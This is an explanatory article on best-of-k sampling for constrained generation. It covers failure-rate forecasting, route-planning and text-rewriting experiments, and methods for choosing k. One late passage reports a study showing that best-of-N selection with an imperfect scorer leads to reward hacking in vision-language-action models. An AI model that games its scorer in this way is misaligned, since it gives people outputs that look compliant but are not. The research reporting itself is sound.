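The outer columns are also the lowest and highest failure rates that any distribution with these counts can have. The middle column is the Beta forecast from earlier. All three fit the counts perfectly.

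These success rates come from a classical method for approximating integrals. It replaces an even spread with a few well-chosen points that give exact averages for polynomials up to some degree. Singh and Singh do the same with n = 64. The even spread and its finite substitute give the same counts in 64 draws, but the even spread has a failure rate of 1/(k + 1), while the substitute's failure rate eventually falls exponentially with k.

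Assuming that the curve follows a power law doesn't fully remove the ambiguity. Singh and Singh add a small multiple of a *Legendre polynomial* of degree n + 1 to the density of p. The product of this polynomial with any polynomial of lower degree integrates to zero, so adding it leaves the first n moments unchanged, but it changes the density near p = 0, which controls the curve at large k. With n = 64, they construct two distributions that give the same distribution of counts and have the same power-law exponent, but whose failure rates eventually differ by a factor of five. In another pair, even the exponents differ, with failure falling as 1/k in one case and 1/k² in the other. For n = 64, these two curves stay close until k is in the thousands, so using the wrong exponent would have little effect on a forecast at k = 200.

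Statisticians have long known about this problem. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) describes assuming a Beta distribution as a common remedy. Wildlife surveys face a similar problem when some animals are harder to catch than others. *Minimum chi-square method for estimating population size in capture-recapture experiments* cites a 2003 result that populations of very different sizes can produce roughly the same record of captures.

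Pooling information across prompts still helps. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) showed in *Learning Populations of Parameters* that, with enough prompts, the average error in the recovered distribution of success rates can shrink in proportion to 1/n, compared with only 1/√n in the worst case when using each prompt's own pass rate. They also proved that no method can beat the 1/n rate, however many prompts there are.

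Occasionally, the counts determine the whole distribution, and therefore the failure rate for every k. Tian and colleagues give the example of many coins, each tossed twice, where a quarter land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice, and half land once each way. If p is a coin's chance of heads, the average of p is 1/2 and the average of p² is 1/4, so the variance of p is zero and every coin must be fair.

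Singh and Singh's theorem assumes the prompts are a random sample and uses only the pooled counts. On a fixed, labelled benchmark, each prompt's count relates to its own success rate p, and formally nothing is undetermined. This helps little at n = 16, where a prompt with no passes could have any success rate from zero to about 17%.

### How wide the range is in real data

Singh and Singh measured how much this matters using the public data from Brown and colleagues' *Large Language Monkeys*, which has 10,000 attempts at each problem. They treated the observed success rates as the true rates and calculated the success counts that would result if infinitely many such problems each got 16 or 64 draws. They then found the lowest and highest failure rates at k = 1,000 consistent with those counts. With 16 draws, each extreme comes from a mix of only nine success rates, and for the highest failure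 rate, one of the nine is zero.

| Problems and model | Failure at k = 1,000 in the data | Possible range, n = 16 | Possible range, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.73% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.63% to 6.83% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.14% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.08% to 3.19% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.214% | 0.214% to 0.476% | 0.214% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

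At n = 16, the top of the range is 1.5 times the bottom for the coding contests and more than 2,600 times the bottom for the larger model on MATH. All four ranges are much narrower at n = 64, which is still far below 1,000, so the theorem doesn't imply that every forecast beyond n is hopeless.

The relative width for GSM8K is tiny, about 10⁻⁴⁶, because the set of problems is unusual. One of the 127 problems was solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts, and each of the others was solved more than 20% of the time. With 64 draws, nearly every pool without a pass comes from that one hard problem, and the exact shares of pools with no passes, one pass and so on then determine its success rate.

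But this precision requires infinitely many problems of the same kind. In a real test with one such problem, all 64 draws would fail 92% of the time, and the evaluator then couldn't distinguish the problem from an impossible one. The ranges in the table contain no sampling noise, so they are the best any analysis of the pooled counts could achieve without further assumptions.

A simple check, such as whether a large share of failures comes from prompts with p between 1/k and 1/n, can't replace the full calculation. These prompts rarely succeed within the pool but often succeed within k draws. In the GSM8K data, they account for all the failures, but the answer is nearly fixed. Singh and Singh also built artificial problem sets with identical hard problems and different easy ones. Across these sets, the relative width of the range of possible answers varied by a factor of 28 at n = 16 and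 by more than 10¹⁶ at n = 64, because the same n moments have to describe the easy problems too.

### Where the Beta forecast failed

Singh and Singh also fitted a Beta distribution to the counts for n = 64 and forecast the failure rate at k = 1,000. For this comparison, they assigned a success rate of 1 in 20,000 to any problem with no successes in 10,000 attempts, which changes the measured values slightly.

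On MATH, the forecasts were 8.7% for the smaller model and 4.3% for the larger, while the measured values were 6.6% and 3.0%. On the coding contests, the forecast was 72% and the measured value was 68%. All three forecasts were above the 95% interval for the measured value, but they would have been good enough for many purposes. On GSM8K, the forecast was 0.001% and the measured value was 0.21%, about 200 times the forecast. Even the lower end of the measured interval was more than 85 times the forecast. The 126 easy problems dominate the fit, and a smooth Beta curve that fits them puts almost no probability near p = 0, where the one hard problem is.

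This is compatible with Kazdan and colleagues' good results, because they measured errors in coverage. On GSM8K, the forecast coverage was 99.999% and the measured coverage was 99.8%, a difference that hardly affects mean squared error. But the forecast failure rate was one in 100,000 and the measured rate was about one in 500, so a company that promised its customers the forecast rate would fail about 200 times as often as promised.

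A user can test a Beta forecast by fitting it to 16 of each prompt's 64 draws and comparing its prediction for k = 64 with the subset estimate. If the two differ greatly, there is good reason to discard the model. A close match supports using the model somewhat beyond k = 64, but not at k = 1,000, where most of the failures may come from very hard prompts that have little effect on the error at k = 64.

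### An interval that needs no assumed shape

Singh and Singh give a simple interval that holds for any distribution of success rates. It uses only the number of prompts with no passes. Let a and b be the ends of an exact 95% binomial interval for the failure rate at k = n. Then for any larger k, with at least 95% confidence,

a^(k/n) ≤ R(k) ≤ b

The upper limit holds because extra draws never raise the failure rate when the scorer is exact. The lower limit holds because (1 − p)^k equals (1 − p)^n raised to the power k/n, and by Jensen's inequality, the average of that power is at least the power of the average. The failure rate equals the lower limit only if every prompt is equally hard, and it equals the upper limit only if every remaining failure comes from an impossible prompt.

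Suppose that 10 of 200 randomly chosen prompts have no passes in 16 draws. The estimated failure rate at k = 16 is 5%, with an exact interval from 2.42% to 9.00%. For k = 64, k/n is 4, so the lower limit becomes 0.0242⁴, or about 0.00000034. The failure rate at k = 64 is therefore between about one in three million and 9.0%. The upper limit is more useful because it can support a promise that no more than 9% of prompts will fail. The lower limit mostly shows how little we can learn about further draws from the number of unsolved prompts. The full set of counts would give a narrower range. Singh and Singh describe how to calculate it with finite data but don't do the calculation.

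For graded error, similar limits follow from two properties of the curve with an exact scorer: it never rises, and each draw lowers it by no more than the one before. So e(k) is at most e(n), and at least the value reached by continuing the last step in a straight line:

e(n) − (k − n)·(e(n − 1) − e(n)) ≤ e(k) ≤ e(n)

For the ten rewrites, the subset estimates are 0.057 at k = 9 and 0.050 at k = 10. At k = 12, the lower and upper limits on the error are 0.036 and 0.050. These limits don't account for noise in the subset estimates, which is large for a single pool. By k = 18, the lower limit is below zero and no longer useful. With an imperfect scorer, extra draws can raise the error, so neither limit is guaranteed to hold.

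In the example with 200 prompts, measuring the failure rate at k = 64 directly would take only 480 draws beyond the 3,200 already made. The 190 prompts that already have a pass count as successes at any larger k, so only the other ten need more candidates, 48 each. If six of those ten still have no passes, the estimated failure rate is 3%, with an exact 95% interval of 1.1% to 6.4%.

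## Measured curves for constrained generation

The flattening the formulas predict is easiest to see in route planning, where the scorer is exact and other software can compute the best possible answer. Experiments on text are messier because the constraints compete with each other and some scorers are inaccurate.

### Routes through 100 cities

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. In *Stabilized Best-of-K Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, Jolly and Xavier (2026) used 10,000 random maps of 100 cities to test neural networks that build a route one city at a time. Every route is valid, so the violation error is how much longer a route is than the shortest possible one. For each map they drew 2,048 routes, split them into separate groups of k, and averaged the shortest length from each group. This estimate is unbiased, like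 the subset estimator, but noisier, because at k = 128 it uses only 16 groups per map. With 10,000 maps, the extra noise hardly matters.

The table gives their results for an existing training method, Leader Reward, averaged over three training runs. The shortest routes have an average length of 7.765, where the map's side has length 1.

| k | Average length | Excess over the shortest route | Saved by the last doubling | Saved per added draw |
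|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9392 | 2.24% | | |
| 2 | 7.8625 | 1.26% | 0.0767 | 0.0767 |
| 4 | 7.8313 | 0.85% | 0.0312 | 0.0156 |
| 8 | 7.8136 | 0.63% | 0.0177 | 0.0044 |
| 16 | 7.8021 | 0.48% | 0.0115 | 0.0014 |
| 32 | 7.7940 | 0.37% | 0.0081 | 0.0005 |
| 64 | 7.7880 | 0.30% | 0.0060 | 0.0002 |
| 128 | 7.7834 | 0.24% | 0.0046 | 0.00007 |

The second draw accounts for about half of the total reduction in error, and the first eight draws for 81%. Each of the last 64 draws reduces error by about a thousandth as much as the second did. The curve has not reached a floor, however, because each of the last few doublings of k still removes about a fifth of the remaining excess error.

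The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. In *greedy* decoding, the network takes the most likely next city at every step instead of drawing one at random. Greedy routes average 7.8948 in length, clearly shorter than single random draws. Best-of-128 saves 0.111 relative to a greedy route, compared with 0.156 relative to a single random draw. Studies of text often use a greedy output for k = 1, which makes the first part of the curve hard to interpret.

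Jolly and Xavier also tried 800 greedy routes per map, one from each of the 100 cities on each of eight transformed copies of the map. The best route per map averaged 7.7662 in length, 0.02% above the shortest route. If the excess length under random sampling kept falling by a fifth with each doubling of the number of draws, it would be about 0.13% after 800 draws. Varying the candidates systematically seems to shorten the best route much more here than drawing them at random, though this is no longer best-of-k sampling.

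Their own training method rewards a network for routes that could be the best of eight. It was slightly worse than Leader Reward at k = 1 (7.9454) but better at k = 8 (7.7944) and k = 128 (7.7789). Each method had only three training runs. The new method was better in all three at k = 8, but Leader Reward was better in one at k = 128, so the new method's advantage at large k is uncertain.

### Rewriting text to numeric targets

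The steerability study by Chang and colleagues, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, includes a curve for graded constraints on text. Llama 3.1 8B generated the text from prompts such as "make it longer, use less diverse language, and more formal". The targets covered reading level, formality, lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is) and length. The 2,048 requests combined each of 64 source texts with 32 sets of targets. Each request was to change three of the four attributes and keep the fourth the same.

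The prompts used words such as "slightly" and "much" instead of numbers. Chang and colleagues grouped targets and results into the same broad steps before measuring the distance between them, to avoid penalising the model for vague wording. They call this distance *steering error*.

They split this error into two parts. Let s be the source text's position in the space of attributes, r the requested position and y the position of the rewrite. The miss, r − y, has one component along the requested direction, r − s, and another at right angles to it. The two measures are

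miscalibration = size of the component along the request / distance from s to r

orthogonality = size of the component at right angles / distance from s to y

Miscalibration measures how far the rewrite overshot or undershot the request. Orthogonality measures side effects as a share of the total movement. Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.30 and a formality of 0.40, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.70 with no change in formality. A rewrite at 0.60 and 0.60 has a steering error of √(0.10² + 0.20²) = 0.22. Its miscalibration is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. The text moved 0.36 in total, so the orthogonality is 0.20/0.36 = 0.55.

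With four candidates per request, the 8-billion-parameter model reached a median steering error of 0.404. GPT-4.1 gave the best single answers, with a median of 0.429, and choosing positions at random gave 0.770. Each doubling from k = 4 to k = 128 lowered the median by at most 0.031, so the median at k = 128 was at least 0.249. The k^(−1/4) rule, which assumes that rewrites scatter smoothly around their targets in all four attributes, predicts roughly 0.17. This comparison is rough because the rule holds only for large k and describes average rather than median error, but it suggests that the model rarely produces some of the requested combinations.

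The comparison with GPT-4.1 favours the smaller model, because only the smaller model's answers were selected using the error measure. The k = 1 answers used greedy decoding, while the best-of-k candidates were sampled randomly at temperature 1 with some extra restrictions. The gain between k = 1 and k = 4 therefore reflects both selection and the change in decoding method.

Chang and colleagues used steering error both to select the rewrites and to evaluate them. This suits their goal of finding out whether the model could produce good rewrites at all, but it doesn't show that readers would notice the improvement. To check the formulas, they had Llama 3.1 8B compare rewrites with their sources. Its agreement with the formulas ranged from 67% for lexical diversity to 84% for length.

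A simpler test used only reading difficulty and formality, and each request was to change one of them. It compared best-of-128 sampling with reinforcement learning that trained the same model to reduce steering error. All figures are means over 1,024 requests.

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best-of-128, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
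| Single answer, after training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Copying the source text unchanged gives a miscalibration of exactly 1, and the untrained model often came close to that. It returned an exact copy for 13% of the requests. Best-of-128 cut the steering error by 30% and training cut it by 60%, but training did not reduce side effects. (The paper's text gives the trained model's orthogonality as 0.121, which its results table lists for best-of-128.)

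Chang and colleagues also report that training made the two attributes easier to control independently. Before training, side effects (the orthogonality score) were 0.114 higher when a request moved the attributes in opposite directions than when it moved them in the same direction. Best-of-128 barely changed this gap (0.103), while training reduced it to 0.005. But the gap closed mostly because side effects on same-direction requests worsened from 0.216 to 0.322. On opposite-direction requests, they fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

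A rewrite with a lower error can still have an obvious fault. In one example, the trained model was asked to make a news article much more informal, and it added slang and filler words. The rewrite had a steering error of 0.267, compared with 0.564 for an unchanged copy. But its average sentence length also grew from 23 words to 33, which raised the measured reading level by almost three school grades. Best-of-k could favour the same kind of rewrite whenever the generator produces one.

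Training took about 144 GPU-hours. Generating one answer to every request in the set took half a GPU-hour, and best-of-128 took up to eight. If those times are for the main set of 2,048 requests, training would use less total compute than best-of-128 after roughly 40,000 requests. It would also give a lower error on the simpler task.

### Ten instructions and a fallible judge

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, tested how much of the possible gain remains when a language model selects the answer. They gave open models 538 questions with up to ten instructions each, such as avoiding commas or including certain keywords. A short program can check each instruction, so the true error is the share of instructions an answer misses. Llama 3.3 70B, their best model, missed 12% of instructions when each question had two and 34% when each had ten.

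They then compared several ways to improve an answer:

- **Best-of-5 over rewrites:** the model rewrites its first answer five times, and a judge picks the rewrite that seems to follow the most instructions.
- **Best-of-5 over fresh drafts:** the model answers the question from scratch five times, and the judge picks one answer.
- **Detect and repair:** the judge lists the violations in the first answer, and the model rewrites it once to fix them.

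Sampling rewrites of a first answer is still best-of-k, because that answer becomes part of a fixed prompt. The drawback is that all five candidates start from the same text.

With ten instructions, best-of-5 over rewrites lowered the share of missed instructions from 34% to 30% when the judge chose the rewrite, and to 25% when the checking programs chose it. The judge was right about 73% of the time, and its selections achieved slightly less than half of the available gain. For constraints like these, writing the checks in code would help more than a few extra draws.

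Detect and repair used the least computation but improved the answers less. Fresh drafts used slightly less computation than rewrites and gave a smaller gain. Elder and colleagues conclude that revising a draft is generally easier for a model than writing a compliant answer from scratch. That is plausible, but they report exact selection only for the rewrites, so the judge may have been worse at ranking fresh drafts. A more elaborate method, which fixed each violation separately and merged the results, used much more computation for a small gain. Giving the model explanations of its violations made detect and repair slightly less effective.

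Elder and colleagues used five candidates throughout because they saw diminishing returns beyond that, but they give no curve. If the judge selected the candidates in those trials, the diminishing returns may have come from the judge rather than the generator.

The share of instructions missed is a lenient measure of error. If the instructions were independent and equally hard, a 25% share would mean that only about 6% of answers follow all ten. Selection can also make answers less relevant to the question. With ten instructions, 20 of the 538 first answers failed a relevance check, and seven more failed after the extra processing.

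To explain why longer lists of instructions are harder to follow, Elder and colleagues calculate a conflict score from how often the model fails to follow two instructions together. The average score rises from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten, which they interpret as more inherent conflict. But the formula adds up the failures for all pairs and divides by the number of instructions, so the score grows with the length of the list even if no pair gets harder. After correcting for this, the average is between 0.22 and 0.24 for every length. Longer lists therefore contain more pairs that can conflict, but the typical pair is no harder. The score is more useful for comparing prompts with the same number of instructions, where prompts with higher scores had more violations.

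### Feedback in place of blind redrawing

Best-of-k doesn't use a failed candidate, even when the check shows exactly what is wrong. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns the measured error into an instruction for the next edit. The task was to produce English reading passages at one of five difficulty levels, each a range of US school grades. The program calculates a passage's grade by averaging four readability formulas.

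As a baseline, three models wrote passages of 300 or 600 words from a single prompt, and only 21% to 32% of the passages had the right difficulty. The program requested a new passage whenever the length was wrong, averaging about two attempts per passage, but it did not check difficulty.

On average, passages at the two easiest levels were too easy by 1.7 to 3.2 grades, while those at the middle level were too hard by 5.5 to 6.7 grades and those at the two highest by 8.6 to 11.6. Level 4 allows only one grade on either side of its centre, so a typical passage missed it by a wide margin. Blind redrawing would probably succeed quickly at some levels and almost never at others, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

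Their feedback loop starts from an existing passage and works as follows:

1. Code calculates the grade and compares it with the target range.
2. If the passage misses, code chooses an edit: replacing words, changing sentence structure, or both.
3. The model makes the edit.
4. Code keeps the edited passage if it reaches the range or gets closer to its centre, provided that it retains enough of the source's names, numbers and keywords. Otherwise the program discards the edit and tries another kind.
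5. The loop stops when the passage reaches the range, or after five rounds.

| Model | Passages in the target range | Average rounds | Tokens per accepted passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 92.5% | 1.78 | 19,605 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 98.8% | 1.74 | 15,949 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 95.0% | 1.68 | 8,754 |

GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast were also in the baseline test, where they reached 31.6% and 21.1%. The improvement is large, but it can't all be attributed to the loop, because the loop edited existing passages while the baseline wrote new ones. Zhou and colleagues give no token counts for the baseline, so we don't know how many extra tokens the improvement required. They acknowledge that the loop optimises the same readability score that defines success, and that they have no evidence from human readers. Their content check would also miss a change from "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased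 by 20 percent".

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the task needs feedback rather than a better prompt, but their own handling of length weakens this conclusion. Passages in pilot runs were too short, especially at the easy levels, so they requested up to 1.4 times the desired number of words. The average length error in the baseline was then only 7% to 12%, though the retries also helped. A similar correction for difficulty might have moved many more passages into range, and best-of-k could then have dealt with much of the remaining random variation.

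*Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (2025) supports this combination for summaries with a target length. Selecting from several samples worked best when the model produced some summaries of the right length. When it rarely did, changing the request so that more summaries came close to the target made selection much more effective. Repeated revision showed fewer signs of diminishing returns than repeated sampling.

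*A Multi-Agent Framework for Feature-Constrained Difficulty Control in Reading Comprehension Item Generation* (Hwang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap between single attempts and revision. The test questions had to meet constraints on six features, including vocabulary, sentence length and the reasoning required. GPT-5 met 78% of the individual constraints in single attempts, but met all of them together in only 2.5% of attempts. Qwen3-32B never met them all in a single attempt, but did so 92% of the time with a revision loop.

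Hwang and colleagues also tried best-of-5 and best-of-10 without revision. Going from five draws to ten helped much less than going from one to five. Diminishing returns are normal for best-of-k, so this is weak evidence that sampling can't solve the task. The revision loop also had a much larger budget. It needed about 20,000 output tokens to get 90% of passages right, and more than 130,000 to get about 90% of the answer options right. The larger amount would probably be enough to generate hundreds of fresh sets of options, but the experiment stopped at ten, so we don't know whether hundreds would have been enough.

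Sampling can also be combined with revision. Hwang and colleagues revised five drafts of the answer options in parallel and stopped as soon as one met every constraint. With this method, Qwen3-32B needed about half as many rounds as with one draft. Revising five drafts for half the rounds takes up to 2.5 times as many revisions, so the shorter wait costs the user more.

### What can be compared across these experiments

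The main experiments differ in what they measure and in what they treat as a single attempt.

| | Error measure | Scorer | Single attempt | Values of k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jolly and Xavier | Average route length | Exact | Random draw | 1 to 128 |
| Chang and colleagues | Median or mean distance from the target | Exact | Greedy output | 4 to 128 |
| Elder and colleagues | Share of instructions missed | Judge or exact | First answer | 5 |
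| Zhou and colleagues | Share of passages outside the range | Exact | New passage, with retries for length | None; up to five rounds of edits |

These percentage reductions are less comparable than they look. Best-of-8 removed 72% of the excess route length, best-of-5 with exact checks removed about 25% of the instruction violations, and best-of-128 removed 30% of the steering error in the two-attribute test. The route percentage is measured against only the length above the known minimum. As a share of total length, the same improvement is 1.6%. Nobody knows the lowest error the text generators could reach, so the text percentages are measured against total error, including any error that no number of draws could remove.

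All four experiments use rules that code can check, and only Elder and colleagues also test a selector that differs from the final check. None of the text experiments compares redrawing with revision using the same model, the same starting texts, an exact scorer and an equal number of tokens. The feedback loops' high success rates show that revision can work where single attempts usually fail, but not that it uses fewer tokens than best-of-k to reach the same result.

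## Choosing k and recognising the plateau

To choose k from a trade-off curve, the user has to decide what a lower error is worth.

### Putting a price on error

Let v be the value of removing one unit of violation error, and c the cost of one more draw, including its check. Another draw is worthwhile as long as

v · (e(k) − e(k + 1)) > c

With an exact scorer, the gain from each extra draw never grows, so the user can stop at the first k where this condition fails. With an imperfect scorer, the curve can rise and then fall again, so it's safer to calculate the total, v·e(k) + c·k, for every k and choose the k with the lowest total.

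The table applies the rule to the subset estimates for the ten rewrites at two prices per unit of error, assuming each draw costs one cent.

| k | Expected error | Total at 40 cents per unit | Total at $1.10 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.317 | 13.7 cents | 35.9 cents |
| 2 | 0.201 | 10.1 cents | 24.1 cents |
| 4 | 0.123 | 8.9 cents | 17.6 cents |
| 8 | 0.065 | 10.6 cents | 15.2 cents |

When v is 40 cents, a draw is worth its cost only if it lowers the error by at least 0.025. The fourth draw lowers it by 0.029 and the fifth by 0.020, so the best k is 4. When v is $1.10, the required reduction is 0.009 and the best k is 8. A rough guess at v is usually good enough, because the total cost changes little near its minimum. At $1.10, k = 7 and k = 9 each cost only about 0.1 cents more than k = 8.

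Users who have an error target instead of a price need the smallest k that meets it. For a target of 0.10, that is six draws, which give an error of 0.088, compared with 0.103 for five. Because the curve is an estimate, it's prudent to require that the upper end of its confidence interval also meets the target. With several generators, the user finds the smallest k for each and compares the total costs. For a failure rate below 1%, a generator with p = 0.3 needs 13 draws and one with p = 0.8 needs three, so the better generator is cheaper if each of its draws costs less than 4.3 times as much.

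### Deciding while drawing

A program that checks the error after each draw can do better than any fixed k. Economists call this the Pandora's Box problem, in which a player pays to open boxes containing random prizes and keeps the best prize found. If the player knows the distribution of prizes, the best strategy is to stop at the first prize above a fixed threshold. The threshold is the prize value at which the expected gain from opening one more box equals the cost of opening it.

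For the ten rewrites at 40 cents per unit, that threshold is an error of 0.20. If the best rewrite so far has an error of 0.20, three of the ten possible draws would improve on it, by 0.15, 0.08 and 0.02. The average improvement over all ten is 0.025, which is just enough to cover the price of a draw. Stopping at the first rewrite with an error of 0.20 or less takes 3.3 draws on average and costs 8.0 cents in total, compared with 9.6 cents for the best fixed k, which is again 4. Both costs assume that the generator can produce only these ten rewrites.

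In practice nobody knows the distribution in advance. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, estimate the threshold from the scores seen so far and deliberately overestimate it so that sampling doesn't stop too early. On two sets of conversational prompts, their method matched the scores of fixed best-of-k with 15% to 35% fewer candidates. They measured success by the reward model's score, so we can't tell from this result whether the answers were equally good.

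Drawing one candidate at a time is slow. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, allow only two batches. They measure a candidate by its rank u, the share of the generator's outputs that score lower. If the best of the first batch has rank u, a second batch of m candidates raises the expected rank by

(1 − u) − (1 − u^(m+1))/(m + 1)

For m = 4, the expected gain is 0.066 if u is 0.80, but only 0.005 if u is 0.95. The program draws the second batch if the gain outweighs the predicted computation and waiting time. It predicts the wait from how long the first batch took, since a busy server usually stays busy for the next few seconds. In simulations, this rule saved the most when waiting times varied a lot and the first batch's time was a good predictor of the second's. Because the gain is measured in ranks, the program can weigh it against computation and time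 in the same way for prompts whose scores have different scales. Violation error already has a meaningful scale, so for most constraints it makes more sense to weigh the reduction in error directly.

### Why a curve has flattened

A flat curve may mean that more draws are useless, or that something other than k needs fixing. The user should first check that the curve really is flat, using an interval for the difference between two values of k. Four further checks, all on the existing pool, help to find the cause:

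1. Plot the true error twice, once with the scorer choosing the candidate and once with the true error choosing it. A gap that widens with k points to the scorer.
2. Count the prompts whose pools contain no acceptable candidate. No scorer can help with these.
3. Read some of the violations that the scorer accepted, taken from the outputs that best-of-k would deliver at the intended k. A fault that keeps recurring suggests a missing check. If the outputs look fine to a reader, the error measure may be wrong.
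4. Compare the candidates for each prompt with one another. If they are nearly identical, eight draws are worth little more than one.

| Finding | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The exact-score curve still falls, but the scorer's curve is flat or rising | The scorer's mistakes | Improve the scorer, and use a smaller k until then |
| Both curves are flat, and many prompts have no acceptable candidate | The generator | Change the prompt or model, or remove contradictory constraints |
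| Both curves are flat, and the candidates are near-copies | Too little variety | Raise the temperature and estimate the curve again |
| Both curves are flat, and the remaining error is worth less than another draw | None | Stop spending |

The earlier example, where the scorer ranked one bad rewrite first, clearly belongs in the first row. It is harder to show that a prompt belongs in the second row, because a prompt with no acceptable candidate may be hard rather than impossible. A few hundred more draws on those prompts alone would help to tell which.

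Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the first check in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. They had CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter code model, write test cases for a short Python function, and used a trained checker to detect mistakes during generation. The model produced 71.4% of the requested number of distinct, correct test cases with the trained checker and 71.9% with an exact one, a difference well within the noise. They conclude that the generator was probably the bottleneck, so training a better checker would have been wasted effort. In Elder and colleagues' test with ten instructions per question, by contrast, replacing the judge with exact checks roughly doubled the gain.

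If the scorer is at fault and the user can't replace it, softer selection may help a little. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that turn images and instructions into actions, with 75 candidates per choice. Without selection, 43.8% of runs finished the task safely. The better settings raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of that gain. No setting was best for both safe completion and violations under every type of scoring error.

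### The best-looking k

Suppose nine values of k have the same true error, and their estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 2 percentage points. By chance alone, the lowest estimate will be about 3 points below the true error on average, so a user who picks that k and reports its estimate will tend to understate the error. Estimates from a single pool are strongly correlated, which makes this bias smaller, but trying several scorers, temperatures and thresholds as well makes it larger.

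With an exact scorer, the subset estimate never rises with k, so the user can't mistake a chance dip in the estimate for the best k. The estimated total cost can still be too low at the k that minimises it.

The remedy is to choose k on one set of prompts and measure the error on another. Drawing new candidates for the same prompts isn't enough to estimate the error on future prompts, because the chosen k may suit the particular prompts in the sample. The held-out estimate is unbiased once k is fixed, but changing k after seeing that estimate brings the bias back.

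### Choosing k with one rating per prompt

Code can check a word limit on every candidate in a pool, but some outcomes, such as customer satisfaction, are known only for answers that people have already received. HedgeTune, the method from Khalaf and colleagues, requires true ratings for all sampled outputs, whereas the method from Schweisthal and colleagues requires only one rated answer per prompt, plus a pool of unrated candidates that the scorer can rank.

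Their estimate has two parts. First, a model predicts the quality of each candidate, and the program applies the subset estimator to these predictions. Since the predictions may be wrong, the program then adds a correction from the rated answer:

w · (actual quality − predicted quality)

The weight w is how many times more often best-of-k returns that answer than a single draw does. If no two answers have the same score, w is k·u^(k−1), where u is again the share of outputs that score lower.

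Suppose k = 8, the predicted quality of the winner is 0.70, and the rated answer beats 90% of the other outputs. Its weight is then 8 × 0.9⁷, or 3.83. If the model predicted a quality of 0.60 for this answer and it was correct (a quality of 1), the estimate for this prompt is 0.70 + 3.83 × 0.40 = 2.23. No answer can have a quality that high, but the average over many prompts is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. Better predictions make the average less noisy. Statisticians call this kind of estimator *doubly robust*.

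The drawback is that for large k, only answers near the top of the score range have much weight. With 3,973 rated answers to GSM8K questions, the estimate at k = 256 was about as informative as one from 25 answers.

Schweisthal and colleagues therefore propose a cautious way to choose k. For each k, the program estimates the improvement over a single draw and a lower confidence bound on that improvement. It picks the k with the highest bound, or k = 1 if no bound is above zero. The bounds are simultaneous because the program searches over all values of k. Their margin is calculated with a form of bootstrap that gives each prompt a random weight instead of redrawing prompts. With enough data, there is a 95% probability that the chosen k is at least as good as a single draw.

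They tested this on three small models and two reward models, with k from 1 to 256. In each of 100 repetitions, they chose k using the 3,973 rated answers, then measured accuracy with that k on 1,319 separate test questions. The table shows the average change in accuracy compared with a single answer and, in brackets, the percentage of repetitions in which accuracy fell.

| Reward model and generator | Always k = 256 | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
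|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, Gemma 2 2B | +4.2 points (0%) | +4.5 (0%) | +4.0 (0%) |
| OASST, Llama 3.2 3B | −0.5 (100%) | −0.1 (53%) | −0.05 (12%) |
| OASST, Qwen3.5 4B | −1.5 (100%) | −0.8 (73%) | −0.2 (14%) |
| Skywork, Gemma 2 2B | +23.7 (0%) | +22.9 (0%) | +20.6 (0%) |
| Skywork, Llama 3.2 3B | +15.9 (0%) | +15.1 (0%) | +14.1 (0%) |
| Skywork, Qwen3.5 4B | +3.1 (0%) | +2.9 (0%) | +2.2 (0%) |

For Qwen with the weaker OASST reward model, every larger k was worse than a single answer. In each repetition, the k with the highest estimate was estimated to be at least as good as a single answer, but 73% of the time it was worse on the test questions. Choosing k by the lower bound reduced this to 14%. With the better Skywork model, choosing by the lower bound was between 0.9 and 3.1 points worse than always using k = 256.

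The 12% and 14% are well above the promised 5%. At k = 256, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 90% of the time, because so few answers had any weight. When Schweisthal and colleagues also allowed k = 512, the 14% rose to 33%. Users of this method should leave out values of k for which the data provide little information. If code can measure the error of every candidate, the subset estimator is simpler and more precise, and the lower-bound rule works with it too.

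### Spending more on some prompts than others

Using the same k for every prompt wastes money when prompts differ in difficulty. For a pass/fail constraint, the value of another draw after k draws is v·p·(1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that a single draw passes and v is the value of avoiding a failure. If avoiding a failure is worth the cost of 40 draws, the best k is 2 for a prompt with p = 0.9, 7 for p = 0.3 and 14 for p = 0.1. The best k rises with difficulty only up to a point. For p = 0.02 it is 1, because even the second draw is worth less than it costs.

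The user rarely knows p, but failures give some information about it. *Reset-and-Discard*, from Meir and colleagues, attempts every prompt once, removes the solved prompts and repeats with the rest. They prove that no method that makes independent attempts is expected to solve more prompts with the same total number of attempts. This is because each failure makes it more likely that a prompt is hard, so the next attempt should go to a prompt with the fewest failures.

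The proof assumes that the prompts share one budget and differ in difficulty, and that the user values them equally and doesn't know which are hard. The checker can be imperfect, as long as its false-acceptance and false-rejection rates add up to less than 1. If each batch contains several prompts, the user must also be able to wait for later rounds.

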